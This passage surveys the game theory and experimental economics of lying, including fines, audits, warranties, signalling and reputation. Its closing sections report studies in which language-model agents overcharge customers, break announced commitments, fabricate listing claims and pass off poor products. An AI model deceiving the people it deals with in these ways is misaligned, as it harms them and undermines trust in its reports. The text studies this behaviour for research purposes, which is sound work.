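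Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. Both players announced their intentions at the same time, in a game where cooperating was again the better choice only if the other player was more than 7/8 likely to cooperate. According to figures that Charness quotes from the 1997 working version, players announced cooperation 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. When both players had announced it, they followed through half of the time. They followed through 96% of the time in a comparison game, where a player who intended the safe choice gained nothing by misleading the other.

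Aumann was therefore right that a motive to mislead weakens a promise, but wrong if he meant that the promise has no effect, since messages raised cooperation in both studies. The size of the effect remains puzzling. Players cooperated 91% of the time in Charness's version of Aumann's game, more than twice as often as in Clark, Kay and Sefton's, although the risk was the same. The number of speakers is unlikely to explain the difference. Only one player spoke in Charness's version, while both spoke in Clark, Kay and Sefton's, but in a similar game that Cooper and colleagues ran in 1992, messages from both players led to the best outcome 90% of the time, and messages from one player only 53%.

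### Lies that inform and truths that deceive

Under Sobel's definitions, whether a message is a lie depends on what its words mean, and whether it is deceptive depends on what the listener comes to believe, so a message can be one without being the other. In the swapped code, an adviser who calls a Good product "bad" is lying, but he does not deceive the listener, who ends up certain that it is Good. If he departs from the code one day and calls the product "good", he deceives her without lying, because his statement is true but leaves her certain that the product is Bad.

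The second case also arises in ordinary language. Suppose products are Good, Fair or Bad with equal chance, and the listener takes statements literally. The adviser has a Fair product and says, "It isn't Bad." She now gives Good and Fair a probability of one half each, whereas "It is Fair" would have made her certain. Her belief is an even mixture of the correct belief and the false belief that the product is Good, so the adviser's message meets Sobel's definition of deception. Sobel calls such a statement true but not the whole truth.

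A listener can be deceived without being naive. In the earlier example, the listener does not know the adviser's commission, and the adviser is honest with probability 0.8. When a dishonest adviser calls a Bad product "good", the listener believes there is only a 0.17 probability that it is Bad, whereas hearing "bad" would have made her certain. She is deceived each time this happens, even though she knows exactly how often it does and buying is still her best choice.

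Sobel distinguishes deception from *damage*, which occurs when another message would have led the listener to a better decision. If the adviser is honest with probability 0.3 and calls a Bad product "good", the listener becomes more confident in the product but not enough to buy it, so he deceives her without doing damage. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines count a practice as deceptive only if it has a material effect on consumers, which is closer to Sobel's idea of damage.

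### Sincerity as a rule of the language

Engineers who build software agents can choose what the agents' words mean, rather than inheriting meanings as human speakers do. In the 1990s, they produced two standard languages for agents, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) and the language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Both label each message with the act it performs, such as "inform", "request" or "propose". *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) traces this design to speech act theory, the study of what people do by speaking.

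FIPA wrote sincerity into the definition of "inform". An agent may inform another that p only if it believes p and does not think the other already has a view on p. The speaker aims to make the listener believe p, but FIPA lets the listener decide whether to, based on how much it trusts the speaker's sincerity and reliability. Labrou and Finin added a similar condition to KQML's "tell" when they gave that language a formal semantics. By these rules, an adviser who "informs" a listener that a Bad product is Good is misusing the language.

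The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody outside the agent can check this. Beliefs are internal to a program, and companies that trade through software agents usually will not show one another their code. Some agents have no component that clearly counts as a belief. Even with a complete record of the messages, an observer could not tell which agents had followed the standard, so it gave no practical protection against dishonest ones.

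Singh and others proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment specifies who owes what to whom. An agent that tells another that p commits itself to p being true, whatever it believes, and an agent that promises a refund commits itself to paying it. Anyone with the message record who can observe the facts can tell whether the speaker has met the commitment.

This makes compliance checkable because the test is whether the message is accurate, rather than whether the speaker believes it. An honest adviser whose inspections are right nine times in ten will break his commitment on one in ten of the products he calls "good", while Ibbieta, who meant to lie but accidentally told the guards the truth about Gris, would have kept his. A public commitment makes lying unprofitable only if the speaker loses at least as much by breaking it as he gains from the lie.

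## Lying costs, costly signals and evidence that can be checked

How much a speaker must stand to lose before he stops lying depends on what the lie would bring him. In the advice game with a = 0.5 and c = 1.5, calling a Bad product "good" brings the adviser c − 2a, or 0.5, if the listener believes him. If a false statement also costs him k, honesty pays when

c ≤ 2a + k,

so k has to be at least 0.5. This *lying cost* could be a fine, the work of forging a document, a bad conscience or the loss of future business.

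### Fines and audits

No auditor catches every lie. Let q now be the probability that an audit exposes a lie, and F the fine. The expected fine qF takes the place of k, and honesty pays when

c ≤ 2a + qF.

An auditor who catches half of all lies can keep the adviser honest with a fine of 1. One who catches a tenth needs a fine of 5, and one who catches a hundredth needs 50. Larger fines save money by allowing fewer audits, but an adviser cannot pay more than he owns, and the law may cap the fine. If the largest possible fine is 2, the auditor has to catch at least a quarter of all lies.

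Suppose the fine is 2 but the auditor catches only a tenth of lies. The expected fine is then 0.2, which is too small to make the adviser honest but enough to end the babbling. If the listener ignored him, each lie would cost him 0.2 on average and gain him nothing, so he would tell the truth and she would be wrong to ignore him. In the equilibrium, he calls half of the Bad products "good", and she buys after 40% of his recommendations. When she hears "good", she believes the product is Good with probability two thirds, which makes her indifferent about buying. His gain from a lie (0.4 × 0.5) equals the expected fine. He earns 0.4 per product on average, while she still earns nothing.

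This only works if the auditor fines the statement itself. If the adviser is fined only when the listener has bought a Bad product, her doubts reduce his expected fine and his expected gain in the same proportion. He then always gains by lying, and she never buys. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, note that US securities law uses both kinds of penalty. The regulator can penalise a company for a material misstatement without evidence that investors relied on it, while damages at trial typically depend on the loss it caused.

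Auditors can usually observe the product but not what the adviser believed about it, so they may also fine honest mistakes. Suppose the adviser's inspections are right nine times in ten, and calling a Bad product "good" carries an expected fine of qF. To keep him honest, qF now has to be at least 0.72 instead of 0.5, because one in ten of the products that look Bad to him is really Good, and recommending those brings no fine. An honest adviser also risks the fine on a tenth of his recommendations, so if qF is above 18.5, he stops recommending even products he believes are Good. If his inspections are right only 70% of the time, the range of qF that keeps him both honest and willing to recommend products shrinks to between 1.36 and 5.17.

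### Deposits from AI agents

A fine does not deter a speaker who can disappear before paying it, as a software agent might by taking a new name. Several recent proposals therefore require agents to hand over a deposit, or *stake*, before they report anything. An agent whose report fails a check loses some or all of its stake. This penalty, called *slashing*, cannot exceed the stake.

In *EigenAI* (2026), an operator who runs an AI model for customers puts up a stake, and anyone can challenge a result. If someone does, a committee reruns the computation and votes on whether the output matches byte for byte. This is a sound way to check that the operator ran the computation he claims, but it cannot show whether the model's answer was true or matched anything the model believed.

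*Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes ranking AI agents by their records of working with one another. Checking every record twice would take a lot of resources, so the auditor examines only about 1–5% of them in depth. If an in-depth audit always exposes a false record, the penalty has to be 20 to 100 times what the agent gains from the lie to make lying unprofitable.

Collusion among checkers raises the stake needed to deter manipulation. *AgentCity* (2026) sets the minimum stake according to the chance of detection and the chance that the checkers are working together. By default, three checkers decide by a majority of two, and each honest checker has a 50% chance of noticing a manipulated result. If two checkers must object before the agent loses its stake, three honest checkers will catch half of all manipulations. One colluder reduces this to a quarter and doubles the stake needed. With two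 colluders, no stake is large enough, because the remaining honest checker cannot provide both objections.

When nobody can rerun a computation, some designs rely on votes. *TRUST* (2025) describes people who audit the reasoning of language models and may lose money for an incorrect vote. An honest auditor who errs with probability ε earns on average

(1 − ε)R − εPs,

where R is the reward for a correct vote, P the penalty and s the chance that an incorrect vote leads to the penalty. With R = 1, P = 5 and s = 0.5, an auditor who errs 10% of the time earns 0.65 per vote, but one who errs 30% of the time loses 0.05 and would do better to leave, however honest he is.

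A later paper on the same framework, *TRUST* (2026), defines an incorrect vote as one that disagrees with the consensus, so an auditor who sees an error that the others have missed has a reason to keep quiet. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026), which proposes staked audits of add-ons for language-model agents, reports that truthful voting is an auditor's only stable strategy, but its analysis assumes that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully. If they all voted the wrong way, the same rule would penalise the one who told the truth. The supporting evidence is a simulation of 600 rounds, which does not show how real auditors with money at stake would vote.

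### Signals that cost more when they are false

Speakers can also prove a claim by doing something that would not be worth doing if the claim were false. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used this idea to explain how education could help people get better jobs even if it taught them nothing useful.

Suppose an able applicant produces 2 for an employer and a less able one produces 1. Employers cannot tell them apart, and pay each applicant what they expect him to produce. A year of study costs an able applicant 0.5 and a less able one 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has studied for at least e years and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement is worth 1 to either type. It costs the less able applicant e and the able one e/2. Only able applicants will study if e is between 1 and 2. In general, a signal separates the two types when

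cost if the claim is false ≥ gain from being believed ≥ cost if it is true.

If a year of study cost both types the same, no requirement could separate them. Even a signal that works can be wasteful. With e = 1, able applicants end up with 1.5 after paying for their studies. If half of all applicants were able and nobody studied, employers would pay everyone 1.5. The signal therefore leaves able applicants no better off and each less able applicant 0.5 worse off.

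In Spence's example, both types gain the same from being believed, so their costs have to differ. In the advice game, the gains differ, because a sale brings the adviser 2.0 if the product is Good and 0.5 if it is Bad. Making him pay a flat fee of 0.6 for every recommendation would stop him from lying. If he cared only about his commission (a = 0), either sale would be worth 1.5 to him, and no flat fee could deter lies without also deterring honest recommendations.

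A warranty achieves the same thing without costing an honest adviser anything. Suppose he promises to pay the listener 1.2 if the product turns out to be Bad. Because he shares half of her gains and losses, the payment would cost him 0.6 on balance. The table compares his payoffs when the listener believes him:

| Arrangement | He recommends a Good product | He recommends a Bad product |
|---|---|---|
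| None | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Fee of 0.6 for every recommendation | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Audit that catches a tenth of lies, with a fine of 6 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Warranty that pays the listener 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.1 |

All three arrangements make lying equally unattractive, but only the fee costs the seller anything when he is honest. He offers the warranty with every Good product and never has to pay out. A true signal can be free because the cost of a false one is what deters him from lying. The warranty deters him only if someone can make him pay.

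### The handicap principle and its correction

Biologists long believed that honest signals had to be costly. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that peacocks' tails and similar ornaments are reliable signs of a male's quality because they reduce his chances of survival. He later argued that this *handicap principle* explains all reliable signals, and that their wastefulness keeps them honest.

Many biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model that he said vindicated Zahavi. In Grafen's model, each increase in signal costs a low-quality male more than a high-quality male, much as each year of study costs a less able applicant more. Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that the model supports a different hypothesis, which Zahavi had put forward in 1977. Under that hypothesis, each male invests as much in his signal as his condition allows, and the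 signals evolve despite their costs rather than because of them, since natural selection favours males who invest efficiently.

In 2001, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom showed that a signal can be honest and cost little if cheating costs the signaller. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give a general formula for how much cheating must cost. For example, if one more unit of food would be worth 1 to a chick begging from its parents, then begging hard enough to get that unit must cost the chick at least 1 more than honest begging does. The formula fixes only how steeply the cost rises as the chick exaggerates. The cost of honest begging can be high, zero or even negative, meaning that begging benefits the chick whatever the parents do.

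This result concerns which signals could be stable, and field studies have to establish what real signals cost. But Zahavi claimed that honest signals must be costly, and one counterexample, such as the warranty, is enough to refute that. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) likewise attributes honesty to the potential cost of cheating.

### Exaggeration that listeners discount

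The adviser could choose only whether to lie. When a speaker can also choose how far to depart from the truth, a moderate lying cost leads to moderate exaggeration. Navin Kartik analyses this in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, using the model behind the flood-defence example. The engineer again wants the mayor to spend b more than the right share t, but a claim of r now carries a lying cost of k(r − t)².

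No fixed habit of exaggeration could last when messages were free, but a lying cost makes one possible. Suppose that he adds d to the truth and she subtracts d. If he raises his claim by a small amount x, she spends x more, which is worth 2bx to him, and his lying cost rises by 2kdx. These are equal when

d = b/k.

With b = 0.12 and k = 1, the engineer says 0.62 when the truth is 0.50, and the mayor correctly spends 0.50. He gains nothing from exaggerating but can't stop, because if he said 0.50, she would take the truth to be 0.38.

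An engineer with a true figure near zero exaggerates less, since he doesn't need to distinguish himself from anyone with a lower figure. At the top of the scale, no engineer can claim more than 1. When b = 0.12 and k = 1, all engineers with figures above about 0.83 claim 1, so the mayor cannot tell them apart and spends 0.92. Kartik proves that some engineers bunch at the top in this way however large the lying cost is. Kartik et al. (2007) found that on a scale with no upper limit, even a tiny lying cost allows the speaker to reveal everything.

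We can compare the results with those for free messages:

| b = 0.12 | Mayor's average loss | Engineer's average loss, including lying costs |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages, two intervals | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Lying cost with k = 1 | 0.0004 | 0.027 |
| Full honesty | 0 | 0.014 |

The engineer is better off with the lying cost, even though nearly half of his remaining loss comes from the cost of lies that fool nobody. A lying cost can also make communication possible at biases of 0.25 or more, where messages without one convey nothing. In Kartik's model, some information gets through as long as the bias b is less than k + 0.25.

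The exaggeration does harm when some listeners take it literally. Suppose a share q of mayors are credulous and spend whatever the engineer says, and he cannot tell which kind he is facing. His only lying cost is that credulous mayors may overspend by more than he wants. Away from the ends of the scale, his claim settles at b/q above the truth. If half of mayors are credulous, he adds 0.24. A sceptical mayor subtracts this and spends the right amount, but a credulous one is deceived and overspends by 0.24, twice as much as even the engineer would like. As the share of sceptics rises, he exaggerates more, and the remaining credulous mayors overspend by more.

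### Penalties for untruth and penalties for deception

A regulator could fine speakers for saying what is literally false or for leaving listeners with false beliefs. Bertomeu and Cheynel compare these two rules when language is imperfect. In one of their examples, a job applicant's grades reflect his ability only roughly. If an able applicant with unlucky grades describes himself as his grades suggest, he tells the literal truth but gives employers a poor idea of his ability. If he claims more, he departs from the record but may give them a better idea of what he can do.

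In the model, the applicant gains from raising the employer's opinion of him. He faces one penalty that grows with the distance between his claim and his record, and another that grows with the distance between the employer's belief and the truth. The table applies the model's formulas to a case in which ability and luck vary equally. It gives exaggeration in standard deviations of ability, and information as the share of the variation in ability that the employer can infer.

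| Weight on untruth | Weight on deception | Average exaggeration | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 72% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 62% |

Adding a penalty for deception makes reports more informative but also more inflated. The inflation does not matter to an employer who expects it. Doubling the penalty for untruth then cuts the exaggeration by more than half, but it also ties reports more closely to lucky and unlucky grades. Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that the most efficient policy combines a heavy penalty for deception with some tolerance for literal untruth. This policy is difficult to carry out. A court can check a statement against a record, but to penalise deception it has to establish what the listener believed and why. The result also assumes that listeners correctly discount exaggerated reports, so the policy offers little protection to credulous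 listeners.

### Evidence that a speaker can show or withhold

Grossman and Milgrom worked out how much a listener can learn from silence when speakers can withhold evidence but not forge it. Suppose a seller has a certificate that truthfully states a product's value, which is equally likely to be 30, 20 or 10. He can show the certificate or withhold it, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

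1. If no seller showed his certificate, buyers would pay the average, 20. A seller whose product is worth 30 would then gain by showing his.
2. Silence would now mean a value of 20 or 10, so buyers would pay a silent seller 15. A seller whose product is worth 20 would gain by showing his certificate too.
3. Only sellers whose products are worth 10 would be left, so buyers would pay a silent seller 10. It makes no difference to him whether he shows his certificate.

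Economists call this process *unravelling*. It reveals everything even though no law requires disclosure and every seller would like buyers to overestimate his product. Vague statements don't help him either. If a seller truthfully says his product is worth "at least 10", a sceptical buyer assumes it is worth exactly 10, because the seller would have claimed more if he could.

A cost of disclosure can stop the process partway. If showing a certificate costs 6, the seller with the best product still shows it, because he keeps 24. The middle seller would keep only 14 by disclosing but gets 15 by staying silent, so he stays silent, as does the worst seller. If the cost were 4, the middle seller would keep 16 and disclose.

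Unravelling also stops if buyers are unsure whether the seller has any evidence, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose only half of sellers have a certificate, and the rest do not know what their products are worth. A silent seller may then have no certificate to show. If sellers with a value of 10 hide their certificates and the others show theirs, buyers should pay a silent seller 17.5. The middle seller still prefers to disclose and get 20, but the worst gains 7.5 by staying silent. If nine in ten sellers had certificates, a silent seller would get only 12.5. A listener can therefore improve disclosure by finding out whether the evidence exists, even if she cannot see it.

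Kartik connects this result with cheap talk in an extension of his model, where the speaker can stay silent at no cost and always wants to seem as high on the scale as possible. As the lying cost grows without limit, the speaker reveals almost everything, as in unravelling. As the cost shrinks towards zero, every speaker claims the maximum and the listener learns nothing.

### How much people dislike lying

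Experiments suggest that many people bear a lying cost even when nobody can fine them. In 2005, Uri Gneezy published an experiment in which a speaker knew how two options, A and B, would divide some money. He told the listener which option would earn her more, and she chose one without ever learning the amounts. Option B was better for the speaker and worse for the listener, so recommending it was a lie. In a comparison group, people chose between the same options without having to say anything. Their choice took effect 80% of the time, about as often as listeners followed the speaker's advice. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, report these results:

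| Speaker's gain from B | Listener's loss from B | Speakers who lied to get B | People who chose B when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

In every case, far fewer people lied to get the money than took it when they didn't have to lie. Speakers also lied less than half as often when the listener would lose $10 instead of $1, even though the speakers gained the same amount. A fixed dislike of lying therefore cannot fully explain their behavior.

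Battigalli and colleagues suggest that guilt explains the pattern. In their theory, a speaker feels guilty to the extent that he thinks the listener will get less than she expected. The theory predicts the order of the three lying rates, though they devised the explanation after seeing the results. It also fits cases where people lie without remorse. They quote a poker player who never lies outside the game but readily lies about the hand he has just held, since other players do not expect the truth. They accept that some people also dislike lying in itself.

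*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of a simpler task, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. Participants privately rolled a die, tossed a coin or made a similar random draw, and were paid according to the result they reported. The researchers couldn't detect individual lies, but they could compare a group's reports with what chance would produce. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. When the top prize was $1 and honest reports would have earned 50 cents on average, they took home about 62 cents. Raising the stakes to as much as $50 made almost no difference. Many people also lied by less than they could have, for example by falsely reporting a five when a six paid more.

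A direct cost of lying could explain much of this, but so could a wish to look honest or a wish to behave like other people. Abeler and colleagues tested these explanations in new experiments with more than 1,600 participants:

- When they raised the share of high-paying draws from 10% to 60%, the proportion of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. A pure lying cost should not depend on how common the high draw is. A wish to look honest could explain the change, since a high report arouses less suspicion when high draws are common.
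- They led some participants to expect that others would report the high result more often. This did not change what those participants reported, which counts against the wish to behave like others.
- People lied less when the experimenters could see the true draw, even though a lie had no material consequences. This again suggests that appearances matter.
- When the draw was visible, nobody reported a worse result than the true one to seem honest.

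Only two of the models considered passed all the tests, and both combine a preference for being honest with a preference for being seen as honest.

We cannot put a lying cost from these results straight into the advice game, because the random-draw tasks have no listener who acts on the report and the money usually comes from the experimenter. *The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments of four kinds, including games with a speaker and a listener. It found that dishonesty varied with the experiment's design, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*. Counting only direct lies may also make people look too honest. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2023) concluded that dishonesty is more common than such estimates suggest.

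Still, even a rough idea of how many people dislike lying helps the listener, because she should follow a recommendation only if more than half of advisers are honest. If advisers also want to look honest, she should expect more lies about Bad products when most products are Good, because a false "good" stands out less.

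## Repeated dealings and reputation

An adviser who expects the listener to come back risks losing later commissions whenever he lies. The listener can impose that loss herself by no longer listening to him, so no auditor has to fine him.

### When future commissions keep an adviser honest

Suppose the adviser cares only about his commission (a = 0), so in a single dealing the listener would ignore him. Now he advises her on a new product every round, with no fixed end. She follows his advice until she discovers a lie, and never again. She discovers each lie before the next round with probability q. His discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to him in this one.

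An honest adviser sells only the Good products, so he earns c/2 per round on average. From the next round on, this income is worth

δ × (c/2) / (1 − δ).

A lie about a Bad product earns him c at once but destroys that income with probability q. Honesty pays when qδ(c/2)/(1 − δ) is at least c, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 2/(2 + q).

If every lie is detected, δ must be at least 0.67. If half are, it must be at least 0.80, and if one in ten is, at least 0.95. The size of the commission doesn't affect these thresholds, because a larger commission raises the value of the lie and of future business in the same proportion.

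Late discovery weakens the threat of losing her trust. If she discovers every lie, but only after four more rounds, his first lie already guarantees that loss, so he may as well lie throughout those four rounds. The δ required to keep him honest rises from 0.67 to 0.89.

A known last round removes the threat. If both know that round 10 is the last, the adviser has nothing to lose in it, so he will lie and she will ignore him. That leaves him no future commissions to protect in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end weakens the threat less. If the relationship has a one in ten chance of ending after each round, an adviser with a δ of 0.95 behaves as if it were 0.855, which is still enough to keep him honest when half of all lies are discovered.

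One unusually large sale can also make lying worthwhile for him. If δ is 0.9 and lies are always discovered, his future business is worth 4.5 ordinary commissions, so he would lie for a single commission larger than that. If she knows which sales are that large, she can ignore his advice on those and follow it on the rest.

Reputation can still matter when both sides know which round is last, if the listener is unsure what the speaker wants. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed that adding a small amount of uncertainty about payoffs gave players a reason to build a reputation in a finite game where standard analysis left no role for one.

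### Building trust in order to spend it

When a listener does not know a speaker's motives, even a dishonest speaker has a reason to tell the truth for a while. In the models in Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the listener has to decide whether to trust the speaker. He becomes credible by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information, and at some point he may gain by using her trust to deceive her.

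For example, suppose the advice game has two products. The adviser is honest with probability 0.8, and otherwise he cares only about commissions. Both players learn each product's quality afterwards, whether or not she buys. The commission is 1 on the first product and 3 on the second, and we ignore discounting.

If the first product is Bad, a dishonest adviser can lie and earn 1, but he then loses the second sale. Telling the truth means giving up that 1 but earning 3 later, because the buyer will then buy whatever he recommends. So he tells the truth about the first product and calls the second one "good" whatever its quality. Hearing "bad" therefore no longer proves that an adviser is honest, and the buyer's trust stays at 0.8.

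If the buyer starts with less trust in the adviser, he has to earn more before she will follow his recommendation on the second product. Suppose she thinks he is honest with probability 0.3 and needs that probability to be at least 0.5. In equilibrium, a dishonest adviser tells the truth about a Bad first product three times in seven. Hearing "bad" then raises her trust to exactly 0.5, and she buys the second product a third of the time. This makes him indifferent between lying to gain 1 now and telling the truth for a one-third chance of gaining 3 later.

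She benefits for as long as a dishonest adviser delays lying. When her trust is 0.8, she earns an average of 0.5 from the first product, compared with 0.3 if dishonest advisers lied immediately. Sobel therefore sees reputation as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

### What a clean record shows

How much a clean record should reassure the listener depends on what a dishonest adviser would have done in the same position. Suppose she starts at even odds, and he has advised her on five Bad products without her catching a lie. (The Good ones don't count, since both kinds of adviser recommend those.)

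| What a dishonest adviser would have done | Lies she discovers | Probability that he is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Lied every time | Half | 0.97 |
| Lied every time | One in ten | 0.63 |
| Waited for a larger sale | Any share | 0.50 |

If a seller has seemed honest over a long record of small sales, a buyer can conclude that he probably doesn't lie at every opportunity, provided she would have noticed the lies. But the record is weak evidence that he will be honest in a large sale, where more is at stake, because a seller who plans to exploit her trust later also has good reason to build such a record.

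### Honest speakers who fear looking biased

Concern for reputation can make speakers more truthful, but *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that it can also make an honest speaker lie. The paper's opening example is a social scientist advising a policy maker. She is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her later advice. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is wrong, even if all she wants is good policy.

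As an example of the model, a mayor asks a consultant whether her town needs a flood wall. The wall is as likely to be needed as not, and the consultant's study gives the right answer three times in four. An honest consultant wants what the mayor wants, while a bought one wants as much spending as possible. She thinks he is equally likely to be either. She spends an amount equal to her probability that the wall is needed. Her loss is the squared difference between that amount and the right amount, which is 1 if the wall is needed and 0 if it isn't. Everyone then learns whether the wall was needed, and she consults him about another project.

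Suppose honest consultants report their findings and bought ones always say "needed". By Bayes' rule, her probability that he is honest moves from 0.50 as follows:

| His report | The truth | Her probability that he is honest |
|---|---|---|
| "Needed" | Needed | 0.43 |
| "Needed" | Not needed | 0.20 |
| "Not needed" | Either | 1 |

An honest consultant who says "needed" loses reputation even when he is right, because a bought consultant would certainly have said the same.

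Suppose his study shows that the wall is needed. If he says so, she spends 0.58, and if he says "not needed", she spends 0.25. Lying raises her expected loss on the wall by 0.22, which an honest consultant minds as much as she does. But it also makes her trust him completely on the next project, which lowers her expected loss there by 0.019. So he tells the truth unless the next project matters more than about 12 times as much as this one.

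Beyond that point, there is no equilibrium in which consultants always report honestly. If honest consultants sometimes say "not needed" against their own findings, that report becomes less informative, so giving it falsely does less damage and is more tempting. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the first report conveys nothing. If speakers know that a listener gives most weight to reports against an adviser's interest, they gain by making such reports whatever they believe.

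Tracking reputations can still be worthwhile because it restrains biased speakers and helps the listener identify them. Morris weighs these benefits against the loss of information that honest speakers withhold, and finds that either can be greater. He also gives an example in which communication can fail even though the interaction repeats forever and the honest adviser is extremely patient.

The distortion depends on the bias having a known direction. In the models of Sobel and of Bénabou and Laroque (1992), the dishonest adviser wants the opposite of whatever is best for the listener, so no particular report looks suspicious and an honest adviser loses nothing by telling the truth. The distortion can also disappear if the adviser is never mistaken or can later prove what he observed, because the listener can then treat any false report as proof of bias.

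### Names that a speaker can discard

All of these results assume that a bad record stays with the speaker. A software agent may be able to change its name easily. If listeners trust newcomers as much as anyone else, an agent that does so loses nothing when its lie is discovered.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argue in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that when new names are free, established members have to treat newcomers worse than they treat one another, or nobody would fear losing a reputation. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

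In the repeated advice game, suppose the listener ignores every new adviser for the first k rounds. A caught liar who takes a new name then loses only k rounds of income instead of all future income. With δ = 0.9, a wait of three rounds is enough to keep advisers honest if every lie is discovered, and six rounds if half are. If only one lie in ten is discovered, no wait is long enough. An entrance fee could replace the wait, but it would have to be 1.1 commissions if every lie is discovered and 2.2 if half are.

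Friedman and Resnick also considered names that people cannot replace. A trusted body would issue each person one name for a given setting, without revealing who was behind it. For software, the name would have to belong to whoever controls the agents, since that person could otherwise start another agent under a new name.

Many copies of one program can share a single record. Suppose ten copies advise ten listeners under one name, all commissions go to the same owner, and any discovered lie ends trust in all ten. If each lie has a one in ten chance of discovery, independently of the others, the owner needs a δ of only about 0.75 to keep every copy honest, compared with 0.95 for copies with separate records. The lower threshold applies only if someone who cares about the total commission controls what the copies say. A copy that valued only its own sales would still need 0.95, and any lie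 discovered would end trust in the other nine as well. A shared name can also mislead listeners if the owner changes the program or its instructions, because the record comes from the earlier version.

### Scores built from other agents' reports

A listener who has never dealt with an adviser has to rely on other people's ratings of him. Those ratings may be unreliable too, since the raters may be rivals, friends or simply mistaken. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes a scheme in which AI agents rate one another's work, and models the rating as a repeated game. Agents caught falsifying or colluding on feedback lose a deposit, reputation and access to later joint work. The scheme therefore depends on detecting false ratings, which may be no easier than checking the original claim.

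False complaints also weaken the incentive to be honest, because they reduce what an honest speaker can expect to gain from continuing the relationship. If δ is 0.9 and a lie adds 50 percentage points to the chance that the listener breaks off, lying becomes the better choice once false complaints end the relationship in more than about 14% of rounds.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a rating rule for this problem. The platform in their simulated market sees only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. It ignores complaints until they slightly exceed the usual rate of mistakes, then lowers the seller's rating for any beyond that. The penalty is heavier for highly rated sellers, because Yang, Wang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise them less. (In the advice game, if trust reduced q from 0.5 to 0.1, the required δ would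 rise from 0.80 to 0.95.) Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89–96% under the other rules that penalised complaints. Because some complaints are ignored, a perfectly calculating seller could still mislead about 2% of buyers without penalty.

### Reputation among language-model agents

Experiments suggest that a visible record does little by itself to make language-model agents truthful. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play four experts and four customers for 16 rounds. Each customer had a big or small problem that only the experts could diagnose. An expert could provide the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one, which amounts to a false report. In some markets customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds, and in others the experts' labels changed every round.

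Experts with no stated objective almost always cheated, whether or not their identities were hidden. When identities were hidden, they intended to give too little treatment about 6 percentage points more often and overcharged about 2 points more often, and both differences shrank over the rounds. The effects were even smaller for experts told to maximise their own payoff. Since everyone knew which round was the last, the theory predicts no effect from reputation. But a more direct explanation is that customers chose mainly by price and kept returning to experts who had cheated them.

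Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested whether agents did what they said they would do. Twenty agents running on gpt-5-mini announced whom they would attack next, if anyone, and the researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with the agents' later actions. The actions differed from the announcements 44% of the time when the instructions did not mention lying, and 65% when they permitted it. Showing agents how truthful their neighbours had been left the overall rate largely unchanged. It reduced attacks by agents that had promised peace, but these were already rare, at about 0.4–2% of announcements. Some of the mismatches may be changes of mind rather than lies.

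Yang and colleagues measured false claims by comparing sellers' listings with product records that the platform could not see. The sellers ran on four models, and in each market 30 sellers competed over six rounds. Lower ratings reduced their sales, but this alone barely changed how much they fabricated. Fabrication fell when a seller whose rating had dropped also received a note to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them. When the note stayed in place after a first drop, the share of added claims that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

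A general note without that advice, given at the same moments, had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. But they also report that a version of the effective note shown every round produced honesty even among sellers who lost nothing by lying, so the wording may account for part of the change.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. Ratings could not have disciplined the sellers, because buyers had enough money to purchase everything on offer, and did. A seller earned 6 by passing off a poor product as a good one and 4 by selling a good one, so a purely self-interested seller would have cheated every time. But only about 46 of 357 sales per run were fraudulent, averaged over five runs, which means something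 other than reputation must have restrained the sellers.

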